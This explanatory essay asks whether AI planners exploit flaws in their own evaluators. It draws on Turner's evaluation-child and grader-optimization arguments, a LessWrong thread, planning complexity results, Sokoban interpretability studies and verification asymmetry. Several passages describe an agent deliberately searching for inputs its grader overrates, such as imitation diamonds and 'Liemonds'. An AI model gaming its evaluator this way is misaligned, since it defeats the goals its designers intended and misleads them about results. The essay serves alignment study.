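# Does every planner exploit its own evaluator?

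## The parts of a planner and the argument about its evaluator

A planner is a system that chooses a course of action by considering its consequences. A chess program is a planner because it considers the positions that could follow a move before making it. Navigation apps also plan, as does a person choosing between three ways to spend a Saturday. Engineers usually divide a planner into four parts: one proposes plans, one predicts what each plan would do, one scores the predictions, and a rule chooses a plan based on the scores.

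People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their designers intend, have long argued about the evaluator, the part of a planner that scores plans. Evaluators make mistakes, so some writers infer that a planner with enough search power will settle on plans that score well only because the evaluator misjudges them, whatever goal the designers had in mind. Others think this is true of some planners but not all.

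### Five ways to get diamonds

Suppose a company gives a planner a fixed budget and one year to get as much diamond as possible. The *proposer* is the part of the planner that produces candidate plans or changes to a plan. In this case it produces five plans: buy rough stones from a dealer, reopen a small mine, rent presses that squeeze graphite into diamond, build a chamber that grows diamond from gas, and manufacture cheap imitation stones.

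The *predictor*, also called a world model, estimates what each plan would lead to, in this case what would be in the company's vault at the end of the year. The *evaluator* turns that prediction into a numerical score. Suppose it adds up the carats of every stone that is clear, hard and brilliant. A *selection rule* then chooses a plan based on the scores. Something must also control the search by deciding how many plans to propose, which of them to work out further and when to stop. In this toy case, the search simply stops after five plans.

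With invented figures, the list might look like this.

| Plan | Score (carats) | Diamond the plan would really yield (carats) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy rough stones | 900 | 900 |
| Reopen a mine | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rent presses | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Grow diamond from gas | 2,200 | 2,100 |
| Make imitation stones | 40,000 | 0 |

The best-known selection rule is *argmax*, which picks the plan with the highest score among those considered. If M(p) is the predicted consequences of plan p and E is the evaluator, the plan's score is S(p) = E(M(p)). On this list, argmax picks the imitation stones, and the company ends the year with no diamonds.

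The imitation plan is a *fooling plan*, a plan p whose score S(p) is far higher than V(p), its worth by the standard the evaluator should track. Many writers call this an *adversarial input*, a term borrowed from research on inputs that cause a trained model to make mistakes.

In the table, the mine plan scores 800 carats too high because the predictor was wrong about the ore. The prediction for the imitation plan is accurate (the vault really would hold 40,000 carats of clear, hard, brilliant stones), but the evaluator counts the wrong thing. Argmax picks the highest score whether the error comes from the predictor or the evaluator, so the mine would have won if the predictor had put it at 50,000 carats. The mine's actual error does no harm because the mine still loses. If the proposer had never listed the imitation stones, the same planner with the same faulty evaluator would have chosen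 the gas chamber, which was scored at 2,200 carats and would have yielded 2,100.

So it matters how a plan that fools the evaluator gets onto the list. Perhaps the proposer simply listed everything a gem factory can make, including imitations. Choosing an imitation from that list is *passive exploitation*, in which the planner picks an overrated plan because ranking favours upward errors, though no part of it was looking for errors. Or perhaps the planner started from the evaluator's test, worked out that it covers clarity, hardness and brilliance, and looked for the cheapest object that would pass. This is *active exploitation*, a search directed at the evaluator's weaknesses to get a high score. The vault looks the same in both cases, but a shorter list gives some protection against passive exploitation and very little against active exploitation, because a search aimed at a known flaw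 needs to produce only one candidate.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Two essays that the alignment researcher Alex Turner published in 2022, the first with Garrett Baker, shaped the current dispute. Turner criticized a pattern he saw in several proposals for safe AI. An "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" evaluates them, and the designers train the actor to want plans that the grader rates as highly as possible. In the vocabulary above, the grader is an evaluator and the actor is a proposer with a motive. Turner argues that the actor goes wrong even when the training works as intended, because it ends up caring about the grader's rating of diamonds, and about diamonds only so far as they raise that rating.

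He explains this with a story about a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She has two options, both unrealistic. She can make him care intensely about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which gives her evaluation-child, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which gives her value-child.

Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to choose plans. The model predicts a plan's results and rates them for hard work and for behaviour, and the boy takes the plan with the highest total rating he can come up with. If value-child foresees that a plan would have him slacking, he doesn't want the plan and drops it, without any such rating step.

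At first both boys do their homework and both mothers relax. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter. His model of his mother now reflects her crush on the gym teacher, so plans that put him near the gym get ratings that are slightly too high. He works a bit less and spends more time by the gym. The exploitation is passive at this stage because he hasn't gone looking for a flaw.

It becomes active once he is clever enough to study the model itself. He sketches out the procedure his mother uses and discovers that human beings are poor graders. A certain string of scribbles on a blackboard, with his head cocked at 63 degrees, makes the model return ten million, while a good day at school gets an eight or a nine. Value-child is just as clever by now but has no reason to look for such scribbles. He uses his intelligence to do his schoolwork and keep his good habits from drifting. Turner does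 not promise that value-child turns out well. In his view, a superintelligent agent with slightly wrong values could still do great damage, but for a different reason.

Whether anyone could produce a value-child is a separate worry. Turner has suggested a way to train an AI to care about diamonds themselves. So8res, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that it would work. So8res argues that the agent would probably come to care about various things that merely correlated with diamonds in training, and that the best possible outcome by those values would likely fill the universe with something other than diamonds.

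Many readers took the essays as an attack on every system that scores its plans. On 26 December 2022, Turner added a clarification to the first one. He used "grader optimization" to mean that the actor's main or only aim is a high output from the grader, not just "optimization that includes a grader". An agent with that aim is a *grader-optimizer*. Turner gives the example of planning a day out with his brother. If he thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has used an internal fun-grader but is not a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would evaluate as most fun.

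By this definition, the table of diamond plans doesn't settle the question, because a planner whose goal is diamonds but whose test for them is poor could produce the same scores and winning plan as one whose goal is a high reading on the test.

In Turner's usage, a grader-optimizer need not tamper with anything. Evaluation-child consults a model of his mother and never touches her mind, and the question "how highly would Albert Einstein rate this plan?" would serve as a grader even though Einstein is dead. The term also does not cover the grades a developer gives during training. Giving an agent a point of reward each time it touches a diamond changes how the agent thinks, but Turner denies that this alone makes the agent want points.

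Turner's second target, which involves no motive, is some theorists' idealization of a planner as an argmax over every possible plan. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general agent with unlimited computing power. The argument for the idealization is that if checking one more plan takes no resources, the planner has no reason to refuse, since it can ignore the plan if it loses. Turner accepts this argument for everyday choices among a few options. He thinks it fails when an agent can do many things at each step over a long time, because a list of all plans includes every plan that would fool the evaluator.

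He allows for harmless exceptions. A grader could give a score of one to a single exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and zero to everything else. Argmax would return that plan without exploiting the grader, because only an approved plan can score well. His claim concerns plans that the designers could not have specified themselves, and finding such plans is normally why they wanted a planner.

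### The planning module as the adversary

A stronger claim came up in a LessWrong question thread, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* The person asking understood why a chatbot's good behaviour has to withstand attack, because it had a hundred million users and some of them were trying to break it. They didn't see where an attack would come from when a system is working by itself. Imagining that the system would try to defeat its own safety properties seemed to them to presuppose that its builders had already failed.

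One answer located the attacker inside the system: "The planning module of the agent will try to break alignment." In this argument, designers create a value function, usually by training, that gives high numbers to good outcomes, and a planning module that finds actions leading to high numbers. Unless the value function is robust to hostile inputs, it probably contains many flaws, where it gives a large value to behaviour that people would call bad. Because the planning module searches for the largest number available and the flaws yield very large numbers, it is in part searching for the flaws.

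The answer gives the example of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards and has three trained networks. An action network suggests actions that are likely to be good, a world model network predicts their consequences, and a value network rates the result. Monte Carlo tree search uses all three to build a branching set of possible futures from sampled actions, and the agent takes the action whose outcome has the highest expected value. These parts correspond to the proposer, predictor, evaluator and selection rule of the diamond example, with a search procedure in control. According to the answer, the action network, the world model network and the tree search together look for inputs that the value network rates abnormally high.

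The author acknowledges that the claim has limits. Not every blueprint contains a box labeled "planning module", though most designs for reinforcement learning agents have parts that do the same job. According to the answer, the language models of the time had no such parts, and neither did Gato, a model trained to predict what a person would do. Such systems need protection from hostile users, not from themselves. But the author could not think of a realistic design for a strong general AI that would avoid searching for flaws in its own value function, and invited readers to propose one.

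Others in the thread stressed that "try to break" need not imply malice. One of them describes a game master who writes home-made rules for a role-playing campaign. The players discover that under these rules bread, garlic and a weak healing potion combine into an enormous explosion, which kills every enemy. They bear the game master no ill will and are just playing hard within the rules. The same commenter quotes the maxim, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Weird states that turn up by accident are rare and scattered, but a process that selects for them can reach parts of the space that the designer never imagined.

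The answer's author later made a similar point with "Liemonds", fake diamonds that cost far less to make and that the agent's value function scores the same as real ones. An agent that fills a warehouse with Liemonds has made no mistake by its own standards. Liemonds are an adversarial input only from the point of view of the people who wanted diamonds. Critics in the thread replied that a planner aims at things in the world, not at its own score.

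Another commenter noticed that "robust" was being used with two meanings. Suppose X is a proxy for Y, as the evaluator's score is for diamonds. Robustness can mean that X remains a good proxy even when someone is trying to raise X while lowering Y. Often, though, the only requirement is that very strong selection for X still brings a matching amount of selection for Y, which is weaker because nobody has to be working against Y. The commenter added that the weaker requirement may turn into the stronger one when X and Y compete for the same limited resource. The diamond company is in that position because money it spends on imitations can't be spent on diamonds.

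### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case for thinking that planners exploit their evaluators has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A planner that produces new plans must find them by search.
2. Search needs a score to tell better candidates from worse ones.
3. The score is wrong somewhere: for some possible plans it lies far above their worth.
4. Selection by score favours plans whose errors run upward.
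5. Enough search therefore ends in a fooling plan.

In the first premise, a plan is "new" if nobody gave it to the planner in advance, so the chair-and-gum grader is not a counterexample. The second premise covers choices made during planning as well as the final one. A planner that builds plans step by step needs some estimate of how promising its unfinished plans are to decide which ones to develop further.

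Turner supports the third premise with three imaginary evaluators of diamond plans, each with a plan that defeats it. The first is a group of enhanced human thinkers who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. Some possible plan contains a sequence of commands that impairs their minds, so that they stop early and write down a huge number. The second is a formula that counts the diamond crystals a model predicts for a date a hundred years away. A plan could produce a huge number of diamonds on that date and none afterwards, or it could score highly because of an error in the model. The third scores a plan by how strongly the agent's own learned concept of diamond responds to the predicted future. Some object that is not much like a diamond will activate that concept more strongly than any real diamond.

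Turner thinks simple goals do not help. He considers petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing tic-tac-toe, and for each goal he expects the same result when a superintelligent actor searches a large space of real-world plans for a high grade. He infers that the problem is the design, not the difficulty of describing the goal. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

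The fourth premise follows from writing a plan's score as its worth plus the evaluator's error. A plan can rank near the top because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the top plans tend to be both to some degree. Turner connects this with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-scored option to be worth less than its score.

The word "enough" in the conclusion can refer to the number of plans a planner considers or to how well it aims its search at high scores. On the first reading, a planner can exploit its evaluator passively, and nothing in the five steps requires it to want a high score. Turner disagrees with the planning-module answer on this point, accepting the conclusion for grader-optimizers and for an argmax over all plans but rejecting it for a planner that merely consults a score while pursuing something else. The planning-module answer makes no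 such exception.

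## Why inventing a plan seems to require search

The argument's first premise is that a planner has to search for any plan that nobody gave it. Counting the possible plans shows why this sounds obvious. Suppose the diamond company has settled on growing diamond from gas, and its planner must work out the details by making twelve decisions in a row, each with ten options. That makes a trillion (10^12) possible plans. A computer that checks a million plans per second would need about twelve days to check them all. With twenty decisions, it would need about three million years.

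Suppose an engineer names three things a good plan will achieve along the way: a building with enough power after the third step, a working chamber after the sixth, and a first batch of clear crystals after the ninth. These *subgoals* split the task into four parts of three steps. Each part has 10^3 = 1,000 possible sequences, so the planner has only about 4,000 partial plans to check.

This reduction in search depends on the parts not interfering. If the planner picks a building whose ceiling is too low for the chamber, it has to go back and redo the first part. But the engineer's advice can be vague. If she offers 100 candidates for each subgoal, the planner tries all 1,000 three-step sequences from the start, notes which candidates for the first subgoal they reach, and repeats this from each candidate it reached until it gets to the goal. It searches from at most 301 places and checks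 at most 301,000 sequences, about three million times fewer than a trillion.

A planner can also search from both ends. If it can trace steps backward from the goal, again with ten options at each step, it needs a million six-step sequences from the start and a million from the goal. It then looks for a pair that meets in the middle.

The planner still searches in all of these cases, but it evaluates different things. A planner that goes through all trillion plans scores every one, including those that fool the evaluator. With known subgoals, the planner only tests whether three steps reach the next subgoal, and it doesn't rank complete plans. It never considers a plan to make imitation stones, because that plan doesn't include a working chamber. A subgoal test can also be wrong (a chamber might pass inspection and still grow nothing), so the planner now depends on those tests and on whoever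 chose the subgoals.

### Where the shortcuts come from

Alignment researchers sometimes use the phrase "babble and prune" for inventing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), johnswentworth argues that people mostly don't plan this way. His example is a busy person who plans a trip to the grocery store without listing complete trips and comparing them. She knows there are a dozen stores around town, so the location can wait. Her calendar is nearly full, so she looks for a free slot first, which rules out most possible trips. Then she picks a store near wherever she will be at that time. When she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, she moves the trip to the end of the day.

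He defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. An observer would judge the plan's consequences to tell whether the search had worked, but the search itself need not spend its time judging the consequences of complete plans. For instance, a standard program for finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller problems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, rather than generating thousands of full routes.

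The program also needs a way to choose which of the smaller problems to work on. A rule of thumb that guides this choice is a *heuristic*, and one general way to produce one is to drop some of the problem's constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line. The length of that line is easy to calculate and roughly indicates which corridors to try first in the real maze. As johnswentworth points out, such heuristics depend a lot on the environment but much less on the goal. Straight-line distance helps find a route between almost any pair of towns, and "find a free slot first" helps a busy person plan a meeting as well as a shopping trip.

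Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, suspected that the babbling was still happening out of sight, since a website that lists the open stores presumably goes through a database of all the stores to find them. In reply, johnswentworth agreed that babbling is fine for a small subproblem. But he said it scales very badly as a problem gets more dimensions, so most of the useful work lies in breaking a big problem into small ones. The arithmetic above supports this, since the planner with three subgoals babbles only 1,000 sequences at a time, which is manageable.

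A heuristic is a score, so these methods support the premise that search needs one, but a score can guide a search without deciding its result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) separates the heuristic, which determines what the search looks at next, from the value function, which determines which plan wins. The route-finding algorithm A\* adds the distance travelled so far to a guess of the distance remaining, and always continues from the place with the smallest sum. Its final choice uses the actual length of the route. If the guess is never too long, as with straight-line distance, a poor guess can slow the search but can't make A\* return a longer route than necessary. Stockfish, a leading chess program, instead chooses its move using a learned estimate of how good the resulting positions are, so an error in the estimate can change the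 move.

### How hard planning is without hints

Subgoals and heuristics are information about a particular kind of problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Bylander studied how hard planning is for a program that has to handle every problem of a given form. STRIPS, a classic notation for planning problems, describes the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the planner can use it, and *postconditions*, which it makes true or false. For example, running the diamond chamber might require a full gas tank and a clean chamber. Running it would make "there are crystals" true and "the tank is full" false.

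Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions, as in the chamber example. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally assume that no fast method solves all of them, though nobody has proved this.

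His method for solving the problem in limited memory shows why it can take so long. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the program picks a possible halfway state. It then checks whether N/2 steps lead from the start to that state and whether N/2 steps lead from there to the goal, using the same method for each check. This is planning by subgoals, but the program isn't given the subgoals, so it may have to try every state as the halfway point, and just thirty true-or-false conditions allow about a billion states.

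Much of the difficulty comes from actions that undo earlier progress. If actions could only make conditions true, the planner would never need more steps than there are conditions. When actions can also make conditions false, the length of the shortest plan can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This holds for all planners that solve this general problem, whether they plan in layers, react to events or adapt old cases.

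Bylander's hardness result concerns the worst problems that the notation can express, so it doesn't show that a typical errand or engineering project is hard to plan. Bylander accepts heuristic methods that solve most cases efficiently when partial or approximate solutions will do. He also found severe restrictions that make planning easy. Under one, each action changes a single condition and never requires a condition to be false. Some borderline cases remain open after thirty years, including the one where actions have one precondition and one postcondition. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as known to be NP-hard, but its exact complexity is still unknown. NP-hard means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of famously difficult problems.

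The blocks world is a standard test in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, and a slightly modified version of it meets the restriction to single changes. A planner can always solve this version by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, but this often moves blocks unnecessarily. Bylander, citing earlier work, reports that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. So a planner can produce a valid plan by following a fixed procedure, but it may have to compare a great many plans to find the shortest one.

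### Plans that come from a recipe

The same thing happens in school algebra. Suppose the diamond company wants 1,800 carats from thirty machines, where a press makes 50 carats and a chamber makes 80. Thirty presses would make 1,500 carats, which is 300 short. Replacing a press with a chamber adds 30 carats, so the company needs ten chambers and twenty presses. This calculation gives the answer without listing and scoring the 31 possible combinations. The standard method for linear equations does the same for thousands of unknowns, where listing the candidates would be impractical.

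*Backward chaining* can also build a plan without ranking alternatives. The planner starts from the goal and works out what it requires, then what each requirement needs in turn, until it reaches things it can do now. Crystals need a running chamber, the chamber needs power, and power needs a contract with the electricity company. If there is only one way to meet each requirement, the chain is the plan. Working backward can involve far fewer choices than working forward. Someone climbing a tree to reach a particular leaf has to choose at every fork, but an ant walking from that leaf down to the trunk never has to choose, because each twig joins only one larger branch.

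Neural networks can learn this trick. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to find paths in trees, and found a circuit that chains backward from the goal. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites this result and a 2023 finding by Saparov and He that language models reasoned greedily and struggled when a proof branched. Branches require search, and the 2026 paper proves that transformers can learn to do it. It describes a transformer that carries out depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. With k layers, the network looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is nine steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Training on suitably chosen examples of worked-out reasoning can produce such a network.

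A plan can be very long and still need no search. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The recipe is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it, using the same recipe for the smaller stacks. For fifteen disks, this takes 32,767 moves. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports a transformer that solved an average of 92% of puzzles with one to fifteen disks. Most of its failures came from arithmetic with numbers absent from its training data, not from choosing badly between plans.

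Recipes are less reliable on long tasks because small mistakes add up. If a planner had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error at each move, only about 4% of its fifteen-disk solutions would be error-free. *Planning with Transformers* also proves that the chance of an error rises as irrelevant text accumulates in the model's input, and stays constant if the planner keeps only what it needs. A long plan will therefore usually need some checking along the way, but checking that each move is legal does not involve ranking plans.

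Oliver Sourbut, another commenter on johnswentworth's essay, describes how a practised person solves a suitable set of equations. She recognizes the type of problem, remembers the method, thinks "yes, this will work" and applies it. She evaluates her choice of method and may wrongly approve it, but she considers only one proposal, so overrating it can't lead her to pick it over a better one.

When a task is both new and long, nobody has a recipe for the whole, though there may be recipes for many of its parts. The planner has to find out how the parts fit together, and at some point it will need to try something and drop it if it fails. The recipes also had to come from somewhere. Mathematicians worked out how to solve equations, and the Hanoi transformer learned its recipe from training examples. When a planner produces a good plan on the first attempt, much of the search may have happened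 before it received the task.

### What ranking a few candidates can add

A short calculation puts a limit on how much of a planner's success can come from ranking. Suppose a proposer draws n plans independently, and the planner picks one by any rule it likes. Choose any set of plans, for example all those that would work, and call it A. Let q be the chance that a single draw lands in A. The planner can only pick a plan from A if at least one of the n draws landed there, so

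P(the chosen plan is in A) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq.

Picking from n candidates therefore multiplies the chance of ending up in A by at most n, even if the evaluator is perfect.

Suppose only one of a trillion possible plans for growing diamond works, and the proposer picks plans at random. Ranking four candidates raises the planner's chance of success from one in a trillion to at most four in a trillion. For a planner that ranks four candidates to succeed half the time, its proposer must produce a working plan at least one time in eight. Finding one plan in a trillion takes about 40 bits of information, and choosing among four supplies at most two. The other 38 come from the proposer, which got them from its training or its designer.

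The bound applies to fooling plans too. If the proposer produces one in a million draws, a planner that ranks four candidates will choose one at most four times in a million. If it ranks a million candidates, it has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and argmax will choose a fooling plan if it outscores every honest one. The bound assumes that the proposer stays the same. When the results of one round shape the proposals for the next, each round can multiply the odds again.

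Turner's case against an argmax over all plans allows for more realistic agents that think of a few plans and choose one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this was not reassuring in itself. He argued that any AI system that helps people with difficult things must act on plans that some process has selected very strongly, however the system works inside. If it considers only two or three plans, they are presumably not random, so we still have to explain how it came up with them.

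The diamond company could make either kind of proposer. If it trains the proposer for years by rewarding whichever suggestions get the highest carat score, the proposer might offer three plans that are all for imitation stones, and the planner would end up with imitations whichever it chose. A proposer that learned by copying the plans of successful diamond growers might offer the same faulty evaluator three plans for real diamonds. A short list protects the company in the second case because the proposer wasn't trained on the evaluator's scores.

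### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

In most planners, the search that went into training is hard to see. Researchers have traced some of it in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like Bylander's general planning problem.

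The networks use a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure. It learned by playing and receiving rewards. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside one of these networks. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity at a single square of the board. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the player made the moves.

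The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once. This is the search from both ends that reduced a trillion plans to two million half-plans. Sometimes the network formed a direct route first, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route was blocked. In other levels, it changed which box would go to which target. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans, though their evidence for this consists of examples rather than measurements.

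The researchers had firmer evidence that the plans control what the player does. In 200 levels where the player could walk a short way or a long way, they altered the activity in the network's last layer to represent the long way. The player then took the long way 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random alterations of similar size. For routes for pushing a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

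The network also plans better when it has more time. The researchers built another 200 levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks the corridor to another box. The network solved none of them when it had to move immediately, but it solved the vast majority when it stood still for a few steps first. A fixed recipe for pushing boxes would not improve with waiting, so this is good evidence that the network does some search for each new puzzle, in addition to using whatever it learned in training.

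Taufeeque and colleagues studied a DRC network in more detail. The network has 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and they identified 59 that hold the plan. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box gets there, the player will push it right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from one move to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%.

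They could then work out the planning method from the network's weights. Some weights extend a path by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it so that a different path can form. When the researchers forced the numbers near a wall to be positive in one large level, the erasing stopped and the network drew a path straight through the wall. Where two paths compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest is left.

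That competition is a selection rule, something like argmax, but the numbers that record a path also serve as its score, so there is no separate evaluator that scores finished plans. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a Q function, which estimates how good it is to take a given action in a given state. The network does have an output that predicts future reward, because its training required one. The researchers think this output probably works by counting the squares in the plan, in which case it depends on a plan that other parts of the network have already made.

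Whether all this counts as search with an evaluator depends partly on definitions, and *Searching for Search*, an essay about what search might look like inside a trained network, says nobody has a clear general definition of search. The Sokoban findings also come from small networks playing one game. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks they trained, but they can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

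Still, they found a case where the network's internal score does not match its training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for each step, so a shorter path is worth more, but the strength of a path in the channels does not reflect its length. The network normally takes the shorter path only because paths grow at a steady rate and the shorter one is complete first. To show this, the researchers set up a level with one path of thirteen squares and another of seven, and planted both in the network's channels with two squares missing from each. The longer path reached the target with a stronger signal, and the network chose it. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. None of the mechanisms they describe searches for overrated paths, so this is a mild form of passive exploitation, in a planner whose evaluator is not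 a separate part.

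## Whether checking a plan is easier than inventing it

Even a planner that has to search for its plans could not exploit an evaluator that never approved a bad plan. Many people expect evaluators to come close to this, because checking an answer usually takes less work than finding one. Solving a sudoku can take half an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A *verifier* is an evaluator that judges whether an answer or plan is correct.

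Both sides of the argument about planners can use the claim that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. If checking is easy, engineers have a good reason to build planners that try thousands of plans and test each one, which is the sort of planner that worries the critics. But easy checking also suggests that the test can be good, which would leave the planner few flaws to exploit.

### What P and NP mean

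Computer scientists can state the asymmetry exactly for some problems, including those with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a partly filled sudoku grid (of any size) has a solution. Such a problem is in the class P if a program can answer it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a reasonably short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For sudoku, the certificate is the completed grid.

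Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains problems that no program can solve quickly in every case. Factoring may be one of them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product. Finding the two primes is practically impossible, but anyone who receives them can check them in a split second by multiplying them.

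The certificate only proves a "yes" answer. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a very large puzzle has none. (Problems in which every "no" has a short certificate make up the class co-NP.) So "this plan reaches the goal" can be much easier to check than "no better plan exists" or "nothing in this plan is dangerous", because the last two are claims about every possible plan and every part of the plan.

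John Wentworth (johnswentworth) thinks people read too much into P and NP. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore means only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. Checking can also be harder, and he gives the example that anyone can write a computer program that eventually halts, but no program can determine, for every program it receives, whether that program halts.

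Several commenters objected that whoever wrote the program should have to prove that it halts. The verifier could then check the proof, or send the program back if the proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter gave the example of someone who multiplies two primes and asks a verifier to confirm that the result is a product of exactly two primes. This is very hard to do from the product alone, but easy if the verifier is also given the primes. How hard it is to check something therefore depends partly on what evidence the proposer has to provide.

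*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, gives a similar result for software. It formalises the common belief that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking proposed ones. It also proves a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks. Rice's theorem is, roughly, that no program can settle interesting questions about the behaviour of all programs, so checking has limits too.

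### Checking a plan against a model

In Bylander's STRIPS notation, where the world is a list of true-or-false conditions, finding a plan can be extremely hard, but checking a finished plan is mechanical. For each action in order, the verifier checks that the preconditions hold, rejects the plan if they don't, and otherwise applies the postconditions. After the last action, it checks whether the goal conditions hold.

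Suppose the diamond company's gas chamber starts the day empty, with a full gas tank. By evening, the company wants crystals in the vault and a full tank again. It can take three actions. *Run* requires a full tank and an empty chamber, and it uses up the gas and fills the chamber with crystals. *Unload* requires crystals in the chamber and moves them to the vault. *Refill* requires an empty chamber, for safety, and fills the tank.

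| Action | Preconditions | Tank full | Crystals in chamber | Crystals in vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | yes | no | no |
| Run | hold | no | yes | no |
| Unload | hold | no | no | yes |
| Refill | hold | yes | no | yes |

The plan passes. If the planner had proposed refilling before unloading, the verifier would have rejected the plan at its second action, because the chamber would still have had crystals in it. Of the 27 possible sequences of three actions, only the one in the table works.

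The difference grows quickly as plans get longer. A planner with ten options at each of twelve steps has a trillion possible plans, but a verifier can check any one of them by going through twelve actions. A thirteenth step multiplies the number of plans by ten and adds one action to the check.

Checking a plan is quick only relative to the plan's length, though, and some planning problems have no short plan. The Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks takes about 18 billion billion moves, and a verifier that checked a million moves per second would need more than half a million years. This is why Bylander's general problem, which is PSPACE-complete, probably isn't in NP. Limiting plans to polynomial length puts the problem in NP, because the plan itself can then serve as the certificate.

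Checking that a plan works also doesn't show that it is the best one. In the blocks world, where finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, a verifier can quickly confirm that a twenty-move plan builds the right stacks. To confirm that it is the shortest, the verifier would have to rule out every shorter plan, and nobody knows a quick way to do that in general.

### Generating plans and testing them

The argument that planners exploit their evaluators depends on the score being wrong somewhere. The STRIPS check is never wrong as long as the model is right, because any plan that passes it reaches the goal in the model. Even if the planner proposed actions at random, or searched hard for a bad plan that would pass, the worst outcome would be finding no plan.

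An exact verifier therefore makes a poor proposer useful. If one in a thousand of the proposer's plans works, 3,000 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one that works, and the verifier will identify it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (ICLR 2025) proves that, even in very simple settings, access to a verifier can make an intractable generation problem tractable for a language model.

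The verifier in that result is unusually powerful because it determines from the beginning of an answer whether any continuation would meet the requirements. A STRIPS planner could use such a verifier after each action to check whether the goal is still reachable. But that check is the PSPACE-complete problem the planner had to solve in the first place. Only a finished plan is easy to check, and the planner still has to find one.

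### When nobody has written down the test

Most people who delegate work don't have a STRIPS goal to check it against. In a later essay, *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, Wentworth considers the keyboard, chair and refrigerator in his house. He expects that researching one of them in depth would usually reveal ways it made his life worse that he would have paid to avoid, but didn't notice when he bought it because he didn't know what to look for. For example, a badly placed screen makes people hold their necks at an awkward angle without realizing it, and when their necks hurt later, they have to do some work to find out why.

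One commenter on the essay described a shopper who wants the best refrigerator by her own long-term values but can't write a formula for that. If an AI gave her a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, she couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what she values. Another commenter replied that this has little to do with complexity classes. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is hard, but anyone can state the problem exactly, and nobody has done that for the refrigerator problem.

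Stating the problem can take most of the effort. A company that hires a contractor to write part of an app could use tools to prove that the code meets a formal specification, but writing the specification may take as long as writing the code. *LLM verification* (2025) lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to check, and whether it fulfils a specification as hard to check.

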